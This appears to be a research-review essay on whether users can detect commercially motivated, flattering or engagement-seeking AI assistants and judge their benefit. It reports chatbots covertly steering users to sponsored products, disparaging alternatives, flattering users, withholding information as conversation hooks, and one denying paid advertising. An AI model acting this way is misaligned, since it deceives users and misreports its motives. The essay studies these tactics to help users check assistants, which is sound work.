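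Each tactic appeared in only one scenario, so the counts partly reflect how blatant that example was. They also cover only the manipulative replies, so a person who distrusted every reply would score perfectly but be no better at judging an assistant than someone who distrusted none. Good judgement also requires not distrusting harmless offers, which these counts don't measure.

### Advertising woven into answers

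Advertising allows a stricter test of what users notice, because the researchers know exactly which products they have promoted. The experiments go beyond what companies are known to do. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the ads that major AI services had publicly documented by May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot showed labelled ads below the answer, and Google could also place ads within the AI summaries in its search results. None had disclosed selling mentions in the generated text itself.

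In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly chosen one in five of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20 percent of the time.

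Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Put them at the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
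| Put them first in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot began to persuade people. Even then, only 22.3 percent of people noticed any bias, and most of those who missed it never became suspicious. Those who noticed it usually identified it correctly, since about 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

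The models' persuasion tactics help explain this. On average, they used 67 more words to describe sponsored books than other books, and they were much more likely to add caveats to the others. People's choice of a sponsored book was more closely associated with these lukewarm descriptions of the alternatives than with praise for the sponsored book. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so the association doesn't prove which tactics worked. But shoppers have little reason to suspect that a chatbot has deliberately made a good novel sound dull.

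Qiu and Mei give a general explanation of why such influence is hard to see. They define commercial influence as how much a commercial intervention changes the chance that an assistant recommends a product. If a sponsor raises the chance that an assistant recommends a certain washing machine from 20 to 50 percent, the influence is 30 percentage points. But a user sees only one recommendation, which the assistant could have made with or without the sponsor. Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing in the reply shows that the assistant left out a better machine.

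Hiding the persuasion roughly halved the detection score but also made the persuasion less effective. The covert chatbot still led people to sponsored books almost twice as often as the search page did. A company that wanted to avoid notice could therefore keep much of its influence by pushing less hard.

Labels had little effect. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could be due to chance, and the figures are compatible with anything from a tiny increase to a fall of about 12 points. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Its detection score of 35.1 percent may understate how many people saw the labels, because Salvi and colleagues asked about bias, and a product openly labelled "Sponsored" may not seem biased.

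An earlier experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), reported in *GenAI Advertising*, tested ads within a chatbot's own sentences. The 179 American participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing cover letters. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers with product mentions, and some got the mentions with a small "Sponsored" link below. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

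About half of the people who had the link didn't notice it. Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One person saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook links to advertisers' websites for references.

People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled ads than when they contained no ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. An ad could plausibly raise trust because a link looks like a source even when someone has paid for it.

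### How trust changes once people are told

Trust fell when people learned about the ads. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o received lower ratings on every quality when the "Sponsored" link was present. Across the experiment, 22 people said ads and product mentions damaged their trust in the chatbot, and some called the practice manipulative. Much of the criticism came only after the survey began asking about products, advertising and manipulation, so the questions may have strengthened it.

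People also object to such ads in principle. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6 percent called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2 percent called them acceptable. Some worried that they would fail to notice hidden ads.

Learning about the persuasion had a smaller effect on what people did. At the end of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take a dollar instead. They then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not statistically significant. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so a 5-point drop is equivalent to about one in seven of them changing their minds.

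This result doesn't show whether users trusted the chatbot, because someone could reasonably keep a novel she wanted to read and never trust its advice again. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Outside the study, sponsored products may be worse, because a company with a poor product may have more need to pay for recommendations.

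Warning people about flattery has a similarly uneven effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. One group saw no banner. The others saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

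Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement lowered their trust in the chatbot's moral character by 0.18 standard deviations, which puts the average person who saw it below about 57 percent of those who saw no warning. It also slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot's performance and their interest in using it again. But neither warning detectably changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict or how willing they were to repair it.

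The warnings may still have helped a little. The results don't rule out a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a reduction of 0.15 or more would matter. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning would lower trust in an honest one just as much.

### What recognising a tactic changes

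Consumer researchers were studying a similar problem long before chatbots. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. This knowledge includes beliefs about how a tactic affects people's minds, whether it is effective and whether it is appropriate.

The assistant advising the woman with the car loan ends with "Most borrowers make one costly mistake here. Want to know what it is?" If she doesn't recognise the tactic, she thinks only about the loan and wonders whether she is making the mistake. If she does, she also learns something about the assistant, and can ask why it left the mistake out of its answer and whether she wants to reply at all.

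A user may lack the spare attention needed to recognise a persuasive motive. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of online research notes, summarises a finding by Campbell and Kirmani (2000) that people's inferences about persuasive motives depend on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have free. Someone trying to fix a coding bug doesn't readily think of such motives and has little capacity free, which fits the participants who noticed nothing wrong as long as they got their answer.

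The model also helps explain why a warning can lower trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence. A user who reads a banner about flattery comes to believe that the chatbot tends to flatter people, but she still doesn't know whether she is wrong in this quarrel, which sentences are flattery or how far to correct for them. She may decide that the chatbot flatters people in general but that she happens to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They also suggest that flattery may work mainly by making people feel understood, a feeling the banners did not reduce.

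A warning that names the tactic in a particular reply gives the user more useful information, which may be why DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues tested, was so much more effective. But the difference between the tasks could also explain the results, because DISARM's users faced a harmful hidden objective rather than a sympathetic listener.

People sometimes prefer a reply even when they recognise that it is manipulative. Shi and colleagues report that participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases in which they recognised the manipulation. This was rare for brand favouritism (1 of 31) but more common for flattery (8 of 25) and undisclosed sources (10 of 19).

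These figures are higher than the recognition counts. If 34 people recognised an average of 7.5 tactics each, that makes about 255 cases, not 310, and only 17 people recognised the flattery, not 25. The figures may include people who understood the tactic only after an explanation, so they are a rough guide to how often people accept manipulation once they know about it.

Some participants noticed the same behaviour as the critics but judged it acceptable. One didn't entirely believe the chatbot's estimate of a user's IQ but preferred a definite, flattering number to a vague answer. Another liked a detailed summary of a paywalled article, although he thought the practice was bad for society. A third said an unexpected personal question could be fun if he were chatting for entertainment. They may be right about casual conversation, but it is less clear that a user asking for advice about a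 quarrel or a debt can judge in advance how much harm flattery will do.

### Complaining, instructing, leaving and staying

Users who object to a reply often tell the chatbot. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, about 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads, while only four clicked the "Sponsored" link that would have explained them. One asked it to remove the part about Nike, and another asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it kept mentioning. GPT-4o usually then put the user's request ahead of the ads. GPT-3.5 did so less reliably, and one participant's final cover letter included a website even though he had repeatedly asked for no links.

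Participants in the interviews by Shi and colleagues proposed preventing the problem by asking the assistant for facts without promotion or flattery, or by telling it that they didn't want to buy anything.

Users can greatly reduce sponsored recommendations with a short instruction. In an earlier test, the operator gently steered 23 leading models, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that test by trying several things a user could say in response. The most effective one reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. With a 47-fold reduction, a model that had recommended the sponsored product half the time would do so in about one answer in a hundred.

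The instruction in the title is a request for a table, and is about thirty tokens, or twenty words, long. A table may help because it puts every option's price in the same column, which makes it harder for the assistant to dismiss the alternatives with a dull description. But the models in these tests had been only gently nudged by an operator. An operator could write firmer instructions, and a table of prices would not stop an assistant from ending with a teaser. The user also has to think of asking for a table, and one interview participant pointed out that people can't avoid what they don't realise is happening.

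Leaving is the most drastic response, and most of the evidence on it is what people say they would do. One interview participant said the only thing he could do about a politically slanted model was stop using it. Some ChatGPT users said they had left over the teasers of March 2026. People probably leave less often than they say they would, since switching takes effort.

Many people who notice these tactics keep using the assistant. Some accept promotion and flattery in exchange for a free or convenient service, and one interview participant said everyone expects ads to be part of the business model. Others dislike a tactic but feel unable to change it. A company's usage figures would count both groups as returning users, along with people who never noticed anything.

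### Mistaken theories about the company

Recognising a persuasion tactic is easier than knowing its purpose. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as including people's assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish. These assumptions are usually safe with a salesman, but a user of an AI assistant has to work out whether the persuader is the model, the company that trained it, a business that built a product on it or an advertiser.

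The people Shi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whom to blame, and their answers depended on the chatbot's tactic. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. Some said that a disclaimer about AI mistakes made the company's responsibility less clear.

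These theories affect trust in different ways. A user who blames the company has reason to doubt its other products too. One who blames the model may expect the next version to fix the problem, and one who blames herself may trust the assistant as much as before.

Users can also see a commercial motive where there may be none. In the scenario about sleep, 31 of 34 people recognised brand favouritism, but the reply contained no evidence that Amazon had paid for the mention. A model may name Amazon because Amazon appeared often in its training data.

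Qiu and Mei point out that a product can also gain an advantage because an advertiser paid the AI company, because the company favours its own products, or because an outsider planted text in a web page that the model reads. These causes can produce similar recommendations, so a user may correctly suspect that somebody has tampered with the advice but wrongly assume that the AI company took a payment.

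Users can make a similar mistake about padding. Someone who gets 600 words in reply to a simple question may suspect that the company wants to keep her reading, even if she pays a flat subscription and the extra words only add to the company's costs. People who pay by the word, as many software developers in effect do, have more reason to be suspicious.

Innocent explanations can also be wrong. Some participants mistook advertisers' links for references, or thought sponsored brands were included because they were popular, so they didn't suspect the chatbot. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also couldn't tell whether an adviser had made mistakes or been told to mislead them.

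Asking an assistant about its motives may not reveal them. One participant in the study by Tang and colleagues asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise. It said no, and he later concluded that it had misled him with something "technically true".

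## Whether time spent and satisfaction track benefit

Users can't see a company's motives, and asking the assistant about them may not help, so they could judge the assistant by its results instead. Someone who uses an assistant every day and enjoys it might reasonably conclude that it benefits her, whatever the company intended. To test that conclusion, researchers have to measure benefit separately from use and enjoyment, and several teams have done so by following people for days, weeks or months.

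### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, report a four-week trial with 981 people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned each participant a way of talking to a chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot, and exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

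The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. In a revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned voices and topics had no significant effect on any of these. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

The link between heavy use and loneliness is much weaker evidence of cause than a difference between the assigned groups would have been. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the voice or the topic. Heavy and light users were not randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the start. Loneliness may lead people to chat more, or something else may cause both.

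As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 participants have a bad month that makes each of them 10 points lonelier on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Of those 30, 24 use the chatbot heavily, compared with 14 of the other 70. Loneliness then rises by an average of 6.3 points among heavy users and 1 point among light users. An analyst could mistake this gap for harm caused by the chatbot. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't remove the gap, because the bad month came afterwards.

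Heavy use may still have made some people lonelier. To find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example by limiting half the participants to ten minutes a day. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for four weeks was better or worse than not using one.

For a user, the result means that long hours with an assistant are neither a sign that it is helping nor proof that it is doing harm. Similarly, most people who see their doctor every week are right to go, even though they are in worse health than people who never go.

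A year-long study gives some idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), a PsyPost report, describes the study, which followed adults in four English-speaking countries (more than 2,000 of them, according to 404 Media). Lonelier people tended to use chatbots more for company later, and people who used them more tended to become lonelier. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still tended to increase their chatbot use four months later, but more chatbot use no longer predicted less connection.

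Even when one event comes before another, a slow common cause could explain both. A long illness might lead someone to start using a chatbot in March and leave her with fewer friends by July. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

### Following advice and feeling better

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial that assigned whether people received personal advice, which is close to the question here. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies and interests. About 95 percent of participants returned two to three weeks later to report how they felt and what they had done.

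Among people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6 percent said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5 percent of the hobby group, who also received suggestions. People were not much more careful when the stakes were higher. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent followed the advice, and people were not detectably less likely to follow suggestions that were riskier or took more time.

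The researchers measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar matters into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The paper's abstract describes personal advice as temporarily reducing wellbeing, but the initial gap may have arisen because the hobby group's pleasant chat raised their scores, not because the advice lowered anyone's.

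Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher, by 0.05. But people who received personalised advice felt no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

People who took the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at follow-up, and rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. But the hobby group showed the same pattern, with an advantage of 0.17 for those who had followed a suggestion, even though a new hobby is unlikely to fix a problem such as a troubled marriage. People who act on suggestions may already be more motivated to change their lives, or acting on almost any harmless suggestion may do people good. Someone who feels better after following an assistant's advice therefore can't tell from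 that whether the advice was good.

Users also want more from advice than wellbeing. A man who successfully contests a parking fine with an assistant's help saves money, even if his mood two weeks later is unchanged. Someone who has a mole examined at an assistant's urging may be more anxious for two weeks and still be much better off. The trial shows that one conversation about a personal problem brought no lasting emotional advantage over one about hobbies, but it does not show whether people solved more of their problems.

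The setting was also safer than ordinary use because an automatic filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, although the researchers judged only 0.09 percent of the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how either kind of conversation compares with talking to a friend.

### Liking an assistant and wanting to return

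Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can diverge, as when a smoker craves cigarettes he no longer enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they can also diverge when people use chatbots.

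The researchers needed versions of one model that differed only in how hard they tried to befriend people. They started with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, claims of feelings and experiences, and displays of interest in the user. A multiplier set the dose:

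adjusted activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

λ sets how sociable the model is, from cold and formal at −1, through its usual behaviour at 0, to its most sociable at +1. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings between these extremes. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional or political issues.

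After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was on a 100-point scale. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the cold ones more.

The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. It was about 6 points higher with the friendly versions. It grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendly ones, while people's sense that the model understood them declined. People who had talked to the friendly versions also expressed more interest in AI companionship in future. But much of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of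 it may have been ordinary sadness at an ending.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks of conversations with an AI model made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. People who used the friendly versions were in slightly better moods just after a conversation, but that advantage faded. Attachment was strongest around λ = 0.5, a moderate setting on the study's scale of how relationship-seeking the model was, since the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at λ = 0.28.

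The researchers also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed over the month.

| Change over the month in Kirk and colleagues | Wanted it more | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers interpret the 23 percent of participants who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. But overall, 68.2 percent of participants wanted the model more and 41.1 percent liked it less. If the two changes were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.411, or 28 percent, would fall into this group by chance. The actual share is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they do for most pleasures.

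Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence that friendliness can make them diverge. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model rather than a cold one, one more showed the dependency pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more for every 11 people, an increase of about 9 points. These effects are modest, but they could reach many people because companies have far more users than the trial had participants.

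Companies use ratings to measure liking and return visits to measure wanting. If people can return more often while enjoying an assistant less, a rising return rate doesn't show that they like it more. Nor can a user conclude that she likes an assistant because she keeps opening it, since she may be acting only on impulse. Cheng and colleagues found that one flattering conversation made people more willing to come back, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people can remain willing after the pleasure fades. Kirk and colleagues required participants to return every weekday, though, so their trial measured how people felt about returning rather than whether they would freely choose to.

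Friendliness had less effect on how helpful people found the model. They rated the friendly and cold versions almost equally helpful, 0.2 points apart, and the difference stayed stable over the month. Users may therefore judge an assistant more accurately by asking themselves whether it helped than whether they enjoyed it.

Even how useful an assistant seems can depend on familiarity. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. For some, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations; for others, it received their answers to a long questionnaire; for the rest, it received neither. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated exposure than on the information it had about the user. A model with no memory can't tailor its advice better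 by the fifth day, so some of the change probably came from users getting used to it. The topic also changed daily, which may have affected how useful the advice seemed.

### Ratings of conversations that may weaken judgement

The trials used volunteers with assigned topics. The largest body of evidence on ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out, and their co-authors include academics. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models grade and summarise the conversations.

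Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation might weaken a user's own judgement. The assistant might distort her beliefs, for instance by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her. She might let it make moral judgements for her, by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the answer. She might also let it make personal decisions for her, by asking what to text a date and sending its reply word for word. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

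Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 percent of those on software development.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it didn't arise only because people give higher ratings when they discuss romantic relationships.

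Ratings were much lower when the conversation showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back upset. A typical complaint was "it wasn't me". But ratings remained above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

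The fall in ratings after regretted actions is partly a result of the method. The researchers identified these cases largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret taking advice tend to rate it badly. Users who were content with the message they sent, or never mentioned it again, would not be counted. The ratings also came from different conversations, so they don't show the same person approving of advice and later changing their mind.

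The high ratings after false beliefs are more informative because the method didn't guarantee them. They also make sense, since a person can't regret a false belief while she still holds it. This makes satisfaction least reliable when a user can't see her mistake.

A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any, however. A woman who asks an assistant to word a difficult text message may know what she wants to say but write badly. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement.

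The researchers also checked whether users' apparent preference for disempowering replies carries over into training. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, then used Anthropic's preference model, which predicts what people will approve of, to choose the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for them, but it did little to reduce them either.

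### Where assistants bring measurable gains

Other experiments have found that chatbots benefit people. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), one group had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot while another wrote journal entries on similar prompts. The conversations improved people's wellbeing. People in the UK trial also felt better after discussing hobbies, but the effect was gone two to three weeks later.

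*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a longer-lasting benefit. Its semester-long trial compared students who had access to the wellness app Flourish with a control group. This is apparently the same app that De Freitas and colleagues tested and found did not use manipulative messages when users said goodbye. Students with the app maintained their positive feelings better than the control group. Loneliness fell in both groups, as expected while students settle in, but it fell faster among those with the app.

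The analysis was intention-to-treat, meaning it counted everyone assigned to the app, including students who hardly opened it. This avoids the problem with heavy and light users in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Students who love an app may differ from those who ignore it, but a random draw decided who was offered this one. The control group was just as important, because without it the researchers could have credited the app with the whole fall in loneliness.

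Another experiment with students had a less encouraging result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how Li, Folk and colleagues compared texting a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, keeping a journal, and chatting with a chatbot they had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

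The two results needn't conflict. Flourish is designed to improve wellbeing, while the other chatbot offered companionship, and the comparison groups differed too. An app can help students more than their usual routine does, but less than contact with a stranger by phone would. The value of an hour with an assistant depends partly on what the user would otherwise have done. Kirk and colleagues raise the same point about emotional conversations. After a month of them, people had slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics.

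Gains are easier to establish when a task has a result that someone can check. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people judged beer reviews more accurately with an AI system's help than alone, a gain the researchers could measure without asking whether people had enjoyed the experience.

When students use an assistant to learn, its benefit should be measured by what they can do without it. A pupil who gets complete solutions to algebra homework might finish in ten minutes and be delighted, while another who gets only hints for the same homework might take forty minutes and find it annoying. If the second pupil does better in a test the following week, the longer and less pleasant session was more useful.

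A fair measure of the time an assistant saves at work has to include the time spent checking its output. A draft that takes two minutes to generate and an hour to correct may save no time, even if the writer is pleased with it at first. For health information, a useful test would be whether people can tell afterwards which symptoms need a doctor. Many users told Pew that chatbots' health information was helpful, but their answers measure satisfaction rather than this ability.

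The clearest evidence of benefit comes from studies of AI used for a definite purpose, such as reducing loneliness or judging reviews correctly. These studies measured progress towards that purpose directly and compared it with progress under other conditions. A general assistant has no single purpose, so its maker would need to know what each user came for before measuring benefit in the same way.

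### What users can learn from their own experience

Enjoyment is some evidence of benefit. An assistant that someone dislikes is unlikely to be improving her mood, and for entertainment, enjoyment is most of the benefit. But it is a poor guide to the benefit of advice, especially in the first few sessions, when a friendly manner appeals most. An assistant that seems dull at first may therefore be worth trying for a second week.

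How often a user returns to an assistant is weak evidence of benefit unless she also considers why she returns. A cook who asks about a new recipe each evening may be getting something new each time. Someone who asks every evening whether her friend is angry with her probably isn't, because she would have stopped asking if the earlier answers had settled the matter.

Regret after following advice is a strong sign that the advice was bad, but its absence is only mildly reassuring. As an invented example, suppose that one in ten pieces of advice a user acts on is bad, and that she comes to regret half of the bad advice and 5 percent of the good. If she regrets following a piece of advice, the chance that it was bad rises from 10 to 53 percent. If she doesn't, the chance falls only to about 5.5 percent, because half of the bad advice never causes regret. Regret about time is easier to recognise,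 because someone who often wishes he had put his phone down sooner can tell without an outside source that he stayed too long.

The most informative everyday signal of benefit is whether the user got what she came for, as long as she can confirm it outside the conversation. The woman with the car loan wanted to decide how much of her savings to put towards it. If she moves $3,000, her next loan statement will show the payment, and she will save about $120 a year.

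She should decide on her goal before she starts, because she may pick up new ones during the conversation. If the assistant offers a month-by-month budget and she types in her grocery bills, finishing the table may feel like an achievement. A month later, she can more easily judge whether she wanted a budget by checking if she has opened it again.

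## How to check whom an assistant is working for

The woman with the car loan can check whether she ever reopens the budget without the company's help. She can make other checks too, but they work better for judging the assistant's competence than its motives, because she can compare its answers with another source but can't test its intentions that way.

### Checking a sample of answers

A user who wants to know how often an assistant is wrong can check a random sample of its answers. Suppose she checks 30 independently and finds no errors. If the assistant gives wrong answers at a rate *e*, the chance of 30 right answers in a row is (1 − e)^30. This falls to 5 percent when

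e = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

An assistant that gets almost 10 percent of its answers wrong would still pass her test of 30 answers one time in twenty. If she checked only ten answers and found no errors, she could rule out only error rates above 26 percent. To rule out rates above 1 percent, she would need to check about 300 answers without finding an error. If she found one error among the 30, she could rule out only rates above about 15 percent.

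After 30 right answers in a row, a user in the learning model who started as if she had seen one right answer and one wrong one should expect 97 percent of answers to be right (31/32). That is her best guess, and it is enough for recipes. For drug doses, where one mistake could be serious, she should pay more attention to the limit, which is the error rate she can't yet rule out.

People tend to check the answers that surprise them, which biases their estimate of how often an assistant is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives a user 200 answers and 20 are wrong, an error rate of 10 percent. Forty of the answers surprise her, and 12 of those are wrong. If she checks only those 40, she will estimate the error rate at 30 percent and miss the other 8 errors. If the assistant tends to confirm what she already believes, most of its errors will not surprise her, and checking only the surprising answers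 will make it look more accurate than it is.

A user can choose which answers to check by rolling a die before reading each one and checking it if she rolls a six. She should still check any other answer that surprises her before acting on it, but leave it out of her tally of checked answers.

Checking a sample of an assistant's answers against another source tests only the current model, and only on the kinds of question in the sample. The sample also leaves out answers that nobody can check. The other source has to be independent. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake because both learned from similar text.

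### Checking for engagement-seeking

Before the conversation, the woman with the car loan can write down "decide how much of my savings to put toward the loan" and compare that goal with what she has at the end. A finished budget would go beyond the goal, but so would a useful warning about repayment fees. She also can't tell from the note whether she or the assistant changed the subject.

A user can check this by counting turns. She marks the point at which she has what she came for, then counts the later turns, separating those that began with her own question from those that began with a hook from the assistant. Suppose she finds 20 hook-led turns in ten conversations, and a week later only 3 of them have produced anything she used. The other 17 prolonged her use without benefit. She can't tell from the count whether the company wanted this, because an unintended habit in the assistant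 would produce the same figures. The case for notes and counts like these rests on reasoning, not on trials of whether they help users judge an assistant.

She can also ask for everything she needs in one reply, including fees and common mistakes. If the assistant then ends by hinting at a costly mistake it hasn't mentioned, it has held back something she asked for, which an honest assistant should rarely do. If it offers an extra anyway, she can accept once and look at what she gets. Anything she needed for her decision belonged in the first reply, though an extra she didn't need may still have been a fair offer. Asking for everything may also get her a padded reply.

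Many assistants let users save standing instructions, so she can tell hers to stop once it has answered, without offers or closing questions. She can then count these hooks in 20 replies before the change and 20 after it, including some from long conversations, and repeat the count a month later. A fall from 14 to 1 would show that she can turn the hooks off, but a company that wanted longer conversations might still allow this, knowing that few users would do it. If the hooks return, the company's system prompt may be overriding her instruction, or the model may be bad at following instructions over a long conversation. In experiments, a one-sentence request for a table greatly reduced sponsored recommendations, which gives some reason for optimism that her instruction will work.

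To test for sycophancy, she can ask the same question in two new conversations with memory turned off, saying in one that she wants to pay down the loan and in the other that she would rather keep her savings. If each reply supports the preference she stated, she has learned little about the loan. If she wants advice about a quarrel with her sister, she can describe it once as herself and once as her sister. Researchers have made similar comparisons and found that even ordinary models made more mistakes when the question included the user's wrong belief.

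This test needs several runs of each version, because a model can give different answers to identical questions. Some change in the advice may also be justified. For example, she may prefer to keep her savings because her job is insecure, which is a good reason to advise a larger reserve. An assistant that fails the test may be sycophantic because users rated agreement highly in training, even if nobody at the company intended to prolong conversations.

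A blind comparison removes the influence of a familiar brand. A friend of the user puts ten of her questions to two assistants, removes anything that identifies them and shuffles each pair of replies. She then chooses the more useful reply in each pair. If the assistants were equally good, one or the other would win at least nine of the ten comparisons only about 2 percent of the time. She may still prefer the more flattering or longer reply, so it helps to judge after trying the advice. Because the method compares single replies, it may reveal nothing about how either assistant behaves when she says goodbye.

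Asking an assistant about its motives is easier than other checks, but the answer is weak evidence. The model has usually not seen the company's experiments or revenue targets, and the company can train or instruct it to give a reassuring reply. Suppose 99 percent of honest assistants and 97 percent of engagement-seeking ones say that they only want to help. A user who began with a 10 percent suspicion that the assistant was engagement-seeking would lower it only to 9.8 percent after hearing this. A confession isn't reliable either. If a user asks, "You're just trying to keep me here, aren't you?", a sycophantic model may agree because the user seems to want agreement.

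### Thinking first

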